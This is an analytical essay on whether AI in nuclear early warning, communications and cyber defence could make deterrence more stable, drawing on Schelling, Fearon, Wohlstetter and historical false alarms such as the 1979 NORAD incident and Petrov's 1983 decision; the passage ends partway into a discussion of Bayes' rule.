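# Could AI make nuclear deterrence more stable? Early warning, communications and cyber defence

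## Nuclear deterrence, command systems and the case for AI

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by making a potential attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. A state that relies on it has to convince its rivals that its weapons would survive an attack, that somebody would still have the authority to order retaliation, and that the order would get through. Much of this depends on radars, satellites, computers and radio links, and since the late 2010s strategists have argued about how artificial intelligence would affect them. Most of the early writing warned of danger. Other analysts think AI in the right places could make a nuclear crisis less likely to end in war, because leaders who trust their warning systems and their ability to retaliate are under less pressure to act quickly.

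### Deterrence and the shortage of time

*The Role of Nuclear Weapons in U.S. Strategy*, a 2022 Department of Defense factsheet, describes deterring nuclear attack as the fundamental role of the US arsenal. The threat of retaliation depends on the weapons that would survive such an attack. Strategists call the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack second-strike capability. In *On the Precipice*, a study of US nuclear command for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) credits two works of the late 1950s with putting the survival of nuclear weapons at the centre of American thinking: Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* and Bernard Brodie's *Strategy in the Missile Age*. The United States now divides its weapons among missiles in underground silos, bombers, and submarines that carry nuclear ballistic missiles. The submarines are the hardest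 of the three to find.

A counterforce strike threatens a second strike because it is meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons, or the means of commanding them, before the enemy can use them. A missile that never receives its launch order is as useless as a destroyed one, so an attacker may find it easier to attack the radio links than the silos.

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis feels pressure to strike first. Two states with enormous arsenals can still lack it. If one believes that a first strike by its rival would destroy its missiles, it has a reason to fire them early. The rival can anticipate this, which gives it a reason to fire even earlier. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study by the research organisation CNA for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) call this the "use-them-or-lose-them" dilemma.

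One way out of the dilemma is launch on warning, which means firing one's own missiles after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. A government can also wait until the first warheads explode, or ride out the whole attack and then decide. Hays notes that American plans contain elements of all three, and that Washington deliberately keeps adversaries unsure which it would choose. Launch on warning saves the silo missiles, but it relies entirely on the warning being correct. A president can recall bombers, but nobody can recall or disable an intercontinental missile in flight.

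A missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and McDonnell and colleagues estimate that forces need 5 to 15 minutes to execute a launch order once they receive it. That leaves 15 to 25 minutes for satellites to detect the launch, analysts to assess it, officers to reach and brief the president, and the president to decide. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, put the decision time in an intercontinental attack at about 15 minutes. A missile from a submarine near the coast could leave only a few minutes. In the 1950s, when the threat came from bombers, leaders would have had hours.

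### The command system and its five functions

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) has to work within those minutes. It consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links through which leaders receive warning, make decisions and give orders to nuclear forces. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) counts more than 250 components in the American system, from satellites and undersea cables to airborne command posts. The armed services added these over decades, each for its own mission, without an overall design. A Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress stresses that the system must nonetheless operate before, during and after an attack on the country.

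The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the most recent statement of US nuclear policy that Hays discusses, assigns NC3 five functions. The first is detection, warning and attack characterisation, which together make up early warning. Infrared satellites detect a rocket's heat within minutes of liftoff, and large ground radars then track the missile. Analysts at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, compare the satellite and radar data and calculate where the missile is heading. Under a rule known as dual phenomenology, two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles must confirm a warning. Characterisation means establishing what sort of attack is under way, because a few missiles aimed at one base would call for a very different response from several hundred aimed at the silos.

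Adaptive nuclear planning gives the president more choices than a full strike or none. Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces, keeps a library of prepared strike options and can tailor new ones as a crisis unfolds. The third function, which the Review calls presidential decision-making conferencing, begins with a secure call to assess the sensor data. If the signs of attack grow stronger, a second call connects the president with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commanders. This call follows a script to save time. A military aide stays close to the president with a briefcase that holds the war plans and secure communications equipment, and the president keeps a card of codes to prove his identity.

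The next function is receiving and executing presidential orders. The Pentagon's command centre turns the president's decision into a short encrypted message and sends it by several routes at once. Submarines receive it while submerged, which limits them to very low radio frequencies that penetrate seawater. If the ground stations are destroyed, aircraft trailing long antennas can transmit on these frequencies. Two people at the receiving end must independently confirm the order before it is carried out. The last function is managing and directing the forces. In peacetime that covers training, deployment and maintenance. In a war it would mean finding out which submarines, silos and bombers were left, and being able to tell their crews to stop.

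What American officers call the always/never rule applies to all five. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never go off by accident or without presidential authority. These requirements conflict. Arrangements that let surviving officers launch after the destruction of Washington also make a mistaken or unauthorised launch easier, while locks and codes that prevent a mistake add steps that could fail under attack. Engineers deliberately built in some delay, including through permissive action links, the electronic locks on most US warheads, so that people have a last chance to check.

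Read literally, the rule does not forbid a president from ordering a launch because of a false alarm, since the order is genuine and the weapons work when ordered. Locks and codes cannot prevent such a launch. The only safeguards are good warning and enough confidence in the surviving forces to hold fire.

### Automation before machine learning

Computers have processed early-warning data for human operators for more than sixty years. From the late 1950s the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, used the world's first computer network to combine radar tracks of incoming aircraft and direct fighters and missiles towards them, which had previously required many people working quickly. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain on which work began in 1957, used automatic signal processing to pick possible missiles out of cluttered returns,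 which unaided operators could not have done. The first Defense Support Program satellites, in place by 1970, detected the infrared signature of a missile's exhaust against the background of the earth. McDonnell and colleagues link the United States' increasing automation of this work to the fall in the flight times of enemy weapons from hours to minutes.

The present argument is about a change in the kind of automation, from systems that follow fixed rules to systems that learn, a distinction drawn by Hruby and Miller. In a rule-based system, such as an aircraft autopilot, people write down the conditions and responses in advance. The system is fast and tireless, and an engineer can trace why it did what it did, but it fails when it meets a case for which nobody wrote a rule. In machine learning, a program extracts patterns from a large body of examples, and its results are probabilistic.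 In a warning system, for example, a fixed rule could raise an alert whenever a heat source exceeds a set brightness for a set number of seconds. A learned model could compare the whole course of the signal with recordings of past launches, fires and reflections, and weigh it together with radar and intelligence data in combinations that no engineer would have thought to specify.

A learned model can, however, go badly wrong on a case unlike its training examples, and since there are no examples of nuclear attack, developers would have to simulate them. It is also hard to say why a model reached a given result, and an officer with only a few minutes cannot question a conclusion without knowing the grounds for it. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), an article for the London policy institute Chatham House, adds that a neural network's decisions, unlike those of a rule-based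 system, cannot necessarily be replicated. This is a less serious problem, and the claim is too broad, because developers can build a trained network to give the same output for the same input every time. For reasons like these, some specialists, including Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, expected in 2019 that nuclear systems would keep using fixed rules.

### The argument that AI would steady a crisis

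Officers might tell a president, during a tense week, that missiles appear to be rising from an adversary's territory. The president would not know whether the attack was real or, if it was, whether the country's forces and the links to them would survive it. Waiting would show whether the attack was real, but it would look ruinous because the country might then be unable to retaliate.

The case for AI is that it can help with both. Software that combines satellite, radar and other data could identify a real launch sooner and give better grounds for dismissing a false one. Software that monitors the communications network could reroute messages when links failed, so that an order given after an attack would still reach the submarines. Software that looks for flaws and intruders in the computers of the nuclear forces could reduce the fear that an adversary has secretly disabled the missiles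 or forged the warning. Each of these gives leaders less reason to rush. A leader who is confident of being able to retaliate an hour later loses little by waiting to learn whether there was an attack at all.

An adversary also has less to gain from a first strike if it expects retaliation to succeed. If it believes that the United States will wait, it has less reason to fear a panicked American launch. Hruby and Miller apply the first point to cyber defence, arguing that states are less likely to base their plans on hacking if they doubt it would work.

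Confidence that forces and communications links will survive an attack matters more than good warning, because it would let a president wait even when the warning was poor. Good warning alone does not have this effect, since a president who is sure that an attack is real but unsure that anything will survive it has a strong reason to fire at once. The strongest case for AI therefore depends on communications links and software as well as sensors.

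In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argue that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making second-strike forces more resilient. For this to work, they say, designers have to divide tasks so that people exercise judgement rather than serve only as a backup. Designers also have to guard against automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output over other evidence or their own judgement. Depp and Scharre add that the Pentagon has to specify which actions a human must perform.

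Drawing on a literature review and two day-long workshops with specialists, McDonnell and colleagues identify four ways AI could lower nuclear risk: safer and more secure weapons, forces and networks that survive better, more time for leaders to decide, and help in winding down a conflict. Some of the extra time would come from sources unrelated to sensors, such as faster execution of orders. They put execution at 5 to 15 minutes, so if automation cut it from 15 minutes to 5, a president would gain ten minutes. They also warn that poor training data, misplaced trust or the loss of human skills could turn the same tools into sources of risk.

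Hruby and Miller distinguish more sharply between applications. They consider AI for reliable communications, including cyber defence, relatively low-risk and probably stabilising, but want it proven first in less dangerous military systems. They are more cautious about early warning. They think AI is likely to help with today's satellites and radars if its risks are managed, but could do serious harm if combined with large new sensor networks, which might also find an adversary's mobile missiles. Messmer accepts that AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate, but points to the danger of false alarms and the scarcity of data from real nuclear crises.

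Much of the literature remains sceptical. McDonnell and colleagues describe a field that at first looked almost wholly at the dangers and only gradually accepted that AI might also make deterrence more stable. Shanahan (2025), a retired general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, grants in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI could improve early warning and the safety of weapons. He still thinks the risks of speeding up nuclear decisions, or of reducing the human role in them, probably outweigh the benefits. His central worry is that AI will give leaders false confidence in what they are seeing. This matters because the stabilising argument depends on leaders' confidence in their information, and that confidence affects a president's decisions whether or not the system is reliable.

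Faster analysis can give a leader more time to think, or it can bring the decision forward. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate" human decisions. McDonnell and colleagues fear a spiral in which the United States, Russia and China each adopt AI to act faster than the others, and all three end up with less time than they had.

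Neither supporters nor critics of AI in nuclear command have much of an operational record to cite. Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3, and Hays reported in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit decision to place it at the system's critical points. The case for AI, like most of the case against, rests on workshops, experience with automation elsewhere, and reasoning about how such systems would behave.

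The AI tools that proponents favour sort data, route messages and defend networks. They are meant to give a human longer to decide, not to make the launch decision themselves, so proponents have no quarrel with official pledges of human control. A few writers have gone further. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American "dead hand", an AI-based system that would ensure retaliation when an attack left leaders too little time to respond. The closest existing system is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that Russia reportedly still maintains. According to Depp and Scharre, if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and communication from headquarters then stopped, it would pass launch authority to a relatively junior officer on duty. Its purpose was to let Soviet leaders wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if they were dead. Depp and Scharre still reject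 such systems because an error in one could start a nuclear war, and they would rather strengthen the forces that have to survive an attack. Hruby and Miller also call automated retaliation highly risky and advise states to avoid it.

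## How uncertainty creates pressure to strike first

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether the fear behind the use-them-or-lose-them dilemma could reinforce itself. Each side might see a small advantage in striking first, too small to justify a war. But each might also fear that the other would strike, and suspect that the other had the same fear, and so on, until these suspicions gave both a reason to attack.

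*The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, gives the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar (Schelling, 1980). Both would be content for the burglar to leave, but either might shoot, believing that the other was about to shoot in self-defence.

Schelling tested this intuition with a simple game. Each side scores 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 if it carries out a surprise attack, minus 0.5 if it suffers one, and 0 if both attack at once. Peace is the best result for both. He then gave each side a fixed chance of attacking anyway, irrationally or by mistake, and assumed that both sides knew these chances. If the chance is 0.2 on each side, a player averages 0.64 by choosing peace and 0.4 by attacking, so both hold back. If it is 0.8, the averages are 0.04 for peace and 0.1 for attacking, so both attack. Attacking becomes the better choice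 once the chance exceeds 0.5.

Above that point war is certain, but below it the rounds of suspicion add nothing, because each player can see that the other has no good reason to shoot. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) likewise identifies four general conditions under which a game stays completely stable even though striking first brings an advantage. A first-strike advantage alone does not drive calm, well-informed governments into war.

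Fear compounds when people shoot out of nervousness, because each can see that the other is nervous. Schelling found that it can also compound between calm governments if they depend on imperfect warning systems. Such a system can miss an attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber, and on a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid of a surprise attack will sensibly act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm. Its rival is then in greater danger and has a reason to do the same. Both sides end up less safe, even though each adjustment makes sense for the side that makes it.

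Schelling calculates that two similar sides that must have identical warning systems would do best with none at all, provided that a successful surprise attack is worth less to them than peace. He also cautions that technical improvements are not always stabilising. An improvement changes the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms, and a government may respond by choosing a setting that produces more false alarms than before. Whether better early warning from AI would make deterrence more stable therefore depends partly on how governments would reset their alarms once they had it.

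### Four things a leader may not know

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack was not automatic, as many Western writers of the 1950s had assumed it was. The journalist Richard Rovere had supposed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that one of those bombers, even in a very strong shelter, would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the enemy's attack.

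Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for any retaliatory force. It has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the enemy's attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy its targets even if they are sheltered. A force that fails at any one hurdle does not deter, however well it does at the others. If two countries could each destroy the other's forces by striking first, Wohlstetter compared them to gunmen in a Western duel, where shooting first is the only reasonable hope of surviving. If both could strike back after an attack, each would have a strong reason not to attack first, and also a reason to take precautions against accidents.

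A leader in a crisis may be unsure about the enemy and about their own country's warning systems, forces and communications. The most immediate doubt is whether an attack is under way, which early warning systems are meant to detect. The leader may also not know whether the country's forces will survive, because that depends partly on the number and accuracy of the enemy's missiles, which the enemy keeps secret. Even if the forces survive, orders may not reach them.

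The adversary's intentions are the hardest of the four to establish. Missile units that leave their bases may be preparing to attack or making themselves harder to hit, and a few missiles in the air may be all of a limited strike or the start of a larger one. In the 1950s President Eisenhower proposed that the two superpowers let each other photograph their territory from the air. Wohlstetter objected that no camera could show what a missile crew intended, or whether a training flight would turn into a raid.

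Each doubt can make the others worse. Someone who already expects an attack will read an ambiguous radar return as confirmation. A president who trusts the submarines but doubts the radio links to them may act much as if the country had none.

### A threshold for launching on warning

A small calculation shows how these doubts affect a decision to launch on warning. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real. Let *W* be the loss from waiting if it is real, and *F* the loss from launching if it is a false alarm. Launching looks better than waiting if

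*p* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

The left side is the expected loss from waiting, and the right side is the expected loss from launching. Rearranging gives the launch threshold, which is how probable an attack must seem before launching looks better:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *W*)

If *F* is 100 and *W* is 40, the threshold is 100/140, or 0.71. If the country makes its forces and communications more resilient, so that *W* falls to 5, the threshold rises to 100/105, or 0.95. The leader would launch once the odds of an attack reached 2.5 to 1 in the first case and 20 to 1 in the second. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. Schelling's condition for a stable game has the same form, since it requires the odds of an attack to stay below the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly holding back.

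*W* covers only the losses that waiting would add, such as silo missiles that the country could have fired and perhaps the means to order any retaliation. It excludes the damage that the enemy's warheads would do whatever the leader decided, because that damage does not affect the choice. If waiting added no losses, the threshold would be 1 and the leader would have no reason to launch before being certain. If the added losses were as bad as launching by mistake, the threshold would be one half.

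Ideally, early warning moves *p* towards 0 when there is no attack and towards 1 when there is. Secure communications reduce *W*, and so does cyber defence of the weapons and their command links. Defending the sensors against forged data also makes *p* more accurate.

Suppose that a false alarm leaves a leader 80 per cent sure of an attack. The leader launches if *W* is 40 but waits if *W* is 5. If better software cuts the estimate to 10 per cent, the leader waits in both cases. Resilient forces can therefore prevent a mistaken launch when the warning is mediocre, and good warning can prevent one when forces are vulnerable. Resilience also makes a confident error less dangerous, but it does not remove the danger. If the software wrongly put the chance of attack at 97 per cent and the leader believed it, the leader would launch at either value of *W*.

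The leader's estimate of *W* can also be wrong. A leader who mistakenly thinks the forces are safe will wait as patiently as one who is right, but the enemy decides whether to attack based on its own estimate. If the enemy has found a weakness that the leader missed, the leader's confidence will not deter it.

The model allows only one choice, between launching and waiting, whereas a real leader might wait five more minutes for another radar to report. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that faster recognition of a launch could give leaders time to think more slowly and deliberately, a benefit the formula does not count. Some precautions also fall between launching and waiting. In 1958 American bombers could take off on a serious but ambiguous warning and would turn back unless they received a specific order to continue. Wohlstetter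 valued this "fail-safe" procedure because it protected the bombers, which reduces *W* in the model, while postponing the final commitment to war.

The model also takes *p* as given, although each side's readiness to fire affects the danger to the other. If one government lowers its threshold for firing, it becomes more likely to attack by mistake, and its rival has to take that into account. The same calculation applies to striking first, before any missile has been launched, with *p* as the chance that the rival is about to attack.

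Doubts about their ability to retaliate may also influence how governments use AI. Horowitz expects states that are confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI than states that are not. He presents this as theory and acknowledges that the evidence to test it does not yet exist.

### War from private information

The threshold model treats uncertainty as a danger, and an influential theory of war partly supports that view. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that because war is costly, two governments in a dispute should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they fail, he argues, is that each has private information about its own strength and willingness to fight. Sharing it would help, but each has an incentive to bluff or hide the truth to get better terms.

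Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew much more than Russia did about the quality of Japan's reformed army. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake by telling them, because they would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. Similarly, in July 1914, German leaders discounted Russia's warning that it would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia, because they expected Russia to bluster whether or not it meant to fight.

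Fearon's model also shows why a first-strike advantage makes disputes harder to settle. Suppose two equally matched states are dividing something worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. (These figures, too, are invented.) Each can expect 0.4 from fighting, which is 0.5 minus the cost, so both prefer peace if each gets more than 0.4. Now suppose whichever state attacks first has a 0.58 chance of winning. Each state then needs at least 0.48 to accept peace, and the range of acceptable shares shrinks from 0.4–0.6 to 0.48–0.52. If the first attacker's chance rises above 0.6, any division will leave at least one state better off attacking. Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many wars. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages aggravate disputes that have other causes.

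The damage from a nuclear war could outweigh the value of anything in dispute. A better chance of winning would then not be enough to rule out a settlement. The main danger would be a first strike that disarmed the victim and so spared the attacker most of the damage. The survival of retaliatory forces therefore matters for bargaining as well as for launch decisions.

Fearon's theory supports the case for AI only up to a point. He is concerned with uncertainty that exists largely because governments want it to. Better radar can help a president learn whether a missile has been launched, but it cannot make an adversary's threats or promises believable. Cyber operations add to the problem. *Cyber Deception versus Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), a book chapter, contrasts nuclear weapons, which a state can brandish, with cyber operations, which depend on deception. A government that had secretly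 broken into its rival's command network could not reveal this in bargaining without giving the rival a chance to repair the damage. If it kept the secret, the rival would continue to negotiate with too much confidence.

### Uncertainty that restrains

Some uncertainty discourages aggression, as Schelling argues in another chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. A threat to start an all-out nuclear war over a minor attack is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A threat to do something that might lead to such a war is easier to believe. Schelling calls this a threat that leaves something to chance. If two people are in a rowing boat and one threatens to capsize it and drown them both, the other will not believe it, but rocking the boat is much more persuasive because it might capsize by accident.

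Military alerts and limited wars can deter a would-be aggressor, whether or not anyone intends it, because they increase the risk that events will get out of control. That risk can be fairly small. A government that threatens certain war and fails to deter its enemy must either fight or back down. If it instead creates a one-in-twenty chance of war, it still has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding war when deterrence fails.

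Schelling's list of what might go wrong includes false alarms and mechanical failures, which better warning and more reliable computers would make rarer. Taken to its limit, his argument implies that governments would provoke each other more freely if they knew that no crisis could escalate out of control. AI is unlikely to give them anything close to that assurance. Leaders would still misjudge each other, and a limited war would still be hard to stop, so much of the deterrent would remain even if false alarms disappeared. It is also a dangerous kind of deterrent, since it works only by exposing both sides to a real chance of catastrophe. Schelling says that, as a general rule, governments should minimize the likelihood of inadvertent war.

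Geist (2023) doubts in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that computers can remove uncertainty from war. He is responding to analysts who fear that AI will combine data from many sensors and expose every mobile missile and submarine to attack. Lin (2025) explains Geist's two reasons in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book for the Arms Control Association. First, some of the data will be wrong, perhaps because the enemy planted it, and more data of uncertain quality cannot show which reports to ignore. Second, as data accumulates, the computation needed to turn it into one accurate picture grows faster than the available computing power. Lin points out that the second argument applies to the worst possible cases, and that an approximate answer might be good enough for a commander in ordinary ones.

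Geist's remaining argument, which does not depend on the limits of computers, is that a state will respond when it sees its missiles becoming easier to find. It can build decoys or interfere with the enemy's sensors, and it can test these measures against its own forces, which it knows far better than the enemy does. Lin compares this to how air forces responded to radar by flying low, jamming it and dropping strips of reflective material. Geist expects AI to help the hiding side most. This argument is the more convincing part of his case, although it assumes that the hider notices the danger in time and can afford to respond.

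If Geist is right, an attacker will remain unsure of finding all the defender's weapons, and that doubt protects the defender. Horowitz explains that an attacker targeting mobile missiles would have to track all the launchers at once across a large country, pass their positions to its own weapons, and hit them before they moved. Suppose the defender has 50 launchers and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has about an 8 per cent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99 per cent per launcher, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one survives. The chances might not be independent, however, because a single discovery about how the launchers hide could expose most of them, and a single successful trick by the defender could save most of them.

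Wohlstetter warned Western strategists "not to confuse our uncertainty with his", meaning the attacker's. Western doubts about the accuracy of Soviet missiles would not deter Soviet leaders, who knew much more about them. An attacker can also study the defender's weaknesses and attack when it has the fewest doubts. The defender should therefore ask how likely the attacker thinks success is, and cannot take comfort from being unsure itself.

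### Whose uncertainty is worth reducing

Each government benefits when the other can tell more reliably whether an attack is under way, because a false alarm in Moscow could kill as many Americans as one in Colorado. Schelling suggested that the richer side might even pay to improve the poorer side's warning system. He compared the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, he argued, the other should buy it. Schelling (2005), *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, makes the more general point that military cooperation with a potential enemy can improve a country's own military position.

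Each government should want to be certain that its own forces and communications would survive an attack, and should want its rival to be certain that retaliation would follow. The rival does not need to know where the submarines are or which radio links would carry the order, and telling it would restore the advantage of striking first. But a government with fragile forces would also claim that they were secure, which is the problem Fearon describes. Visible tests and costly investments are therefore likely to persuade a rival more than declarations.

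Both sides benefit if each can be confident that the other is not planning a surprise attack. But if Schelling is right, doubt about how far a government would go in response to a smaller act of aggression may help to prevent that aggression, and removing that doubt could do harm.

The attacker's doubt about finding every weapon is the uncertainty worth preserving. This complicates the case for AI in early warning, because the large sensor networks that worried Hruby and Miller could also help a country find missiles that have not been launched. In the model, a country that improved its own *p* this way could raise its rival's *W* from 5 to 40. The rival would then be ready to launch when it was 71 per cent sure of an attack, rather than 95 per cent.

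## Detecting a missile attack and ruling out false alarms

In the threshold calculation, a leader decides whether to launch or wait based on *p*, the probability that an attack is real. Early-warning systems are meant to estimate *p*. The American system has produced many false alarms and has never had a real attack to detect, so much of the case for AI in early warning depends on whether software could have recognised those alarms as false.

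### From the satellite to the president

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the US missile attack warning system after it failed twice in June 1980. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes how a warning develops. When satellites detect a heat source, computers compare it with the signatures of earlier Soviet missiles. In a combined attack, coastal radars would then detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch, and northern radars would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes later.

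Other things on the ground and in the atmosphere give off heat like that of a missile launch. Operators must keep the satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch without sending command posts too many irrelevant reports. Hart and Goldwater call this balance a continuing problem, and it is the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms that Schelling analysed.

Duty officers at four command posts discussed doubtful detections in a missile display conference. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 to evaluate possible threats. If the NORAD commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and began measures to protect bombers and command aircraft.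 Four warnings led to threat assessment conferences between October 1979 and June 1980. The last stage, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, but nobody had called one by October 1980.

The conferences still work much the same way. Hays suggests that a report from today's main infrared satellites might be enough by itself to wake the president.

### Where AI could enter

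Machine learning could help first with the satellite data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, suggests that a system could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Computers already did this in 1980, so AI would have to do it more accurately to improve on them, for instance when cloud hides part of the plume.

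Once radars are following an object, software can estimate what it is and where it will land. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software used an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was likely to be a missile. According to Hays, the US Missile Defense Agency has also experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings.

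Sensor fusion combines the data from many instruments into one assessment. A fusion program could detect that a faint heat source and a weak radar return came from the same object, even if neither alone would justify an alert. AI could also monitor the instruments. Agahi points out that unusual patterns in a sensor's readings can reveal a malfunction, so operators could learn that a warning came from broken equipment.

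The Pentagon publicly sought fusion software of this kind in September 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes a request from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces. The unit wants software that combines live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports, and displays the results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably two. Each alert would carry a confidence score and could go to an analyst or directly into an automated process. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) adds that the tools should still distinguish closely spaced objects when the data is degraded, and that companies would demonstrate them in an unclassified test environment.

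This request was for prototypes and covered space and missile threats in general. Lin (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command and control. Public accounts of American work describe requests, development projects and experiments, but none gives a measured error rate for nuclear early warning.

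### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the bombers and silo missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes the alarm to a technician who put a training tape into a NORAD computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls that a distortion and says NORAD was testing its computers with attack simulation software whose output somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the fault.

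Lin argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have classified the simulation as a real attack. A realistic training tape contains the sensor data that an attack would produce, so recognising it as a simulation takes somebody who can look beyond that data. This argument holds if the AI gets its data from the contaminated computer. But the simulated attack was in NORAD's computer, not in the sensors. When the warning centre contacted the radar sites, they reported no attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, and satellite data did not confirm one either. An AI connected separately to each sensor could have found the same contradiction. Lin's argument is therefore strongest against a design in which one program receives everything through one computer, which is also the simplest way to build a system that combines the data.

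Seven months later, errors in the messages that NORAD sent out caused another false alarm. At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. The Pentagon's command centre then received a warning of submarine-launched missiles. NORAD tested its communications lines by continually sending the other command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip had failed and was randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

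Hart and Goldwater found that officers recognised the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were receiving different figures. AI could have made these comparisons, but so could a short program with fixed rules, and NORAD's repairs were similarly simple. It added an error check, changed the test message so that it no longer resembled a warning, and installed a screen showing what it was sending to the other posts, which it previously had no way of knowing. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, said in 1985 that fixing the chip and the lax test procedures had cost more than $16 million.

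Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. The same doubt applies to software that flags faults. If it learns to discount a link that has been sending bad data, it may also discount a real warning from that link.

Machine learning looks more useful for two less famous alarms from those months, both of which led to threat assessment conferences. In October 1979 a radar picked up a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a missile launch and impact. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles in a training exercise, and one of them had an unusual projected landing area. Better trajectory prediction might have settled both cases sooner.

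On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched several intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction to his superiors. According to Depp and Scharre, he thought there were suspiciously few missiles for an attack, and ground radars had not detected them. The usual explanation is that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

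Of the four famous alarms, Petrov's offers the best case for AI, because the error was a misleading pattern in sensor data. A model trained on many similar reflections might have rejected it. But that training would have required recorded and correctly labelled examples, and the satellite system had only recently entered service. Petrov also relied on his idea of how the United States would start a nuclear war, which was not in the satellite data. Horowitz worries that countries that trusted AI completely might employ fewer watch officers or cut them out of the process, leaving nobody to question a false alarm as Petrov did.

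On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. Scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, but at first it resembled a missile from an American submarine. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides opened the briefcase used for nuclear decisions. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Within minutes the crews could tell that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Analysts still disagree about how dangerous the incident was.

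AI might have predicted the rocket's path a little sooner. A second kind of sensor would only have confirmed that a rocket was in flight. The crews needed Norway's notice of the launch. An officer with a copy could have matched it to the radar track, and so could a data-fusion system that included announcements of scientific launches.

### How much an alarm proves

In 1979 some staff doubted the warning from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that officers might have reacted more dangerously if the same alarm had come during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. The same alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis, and we can calculate how much more likely with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

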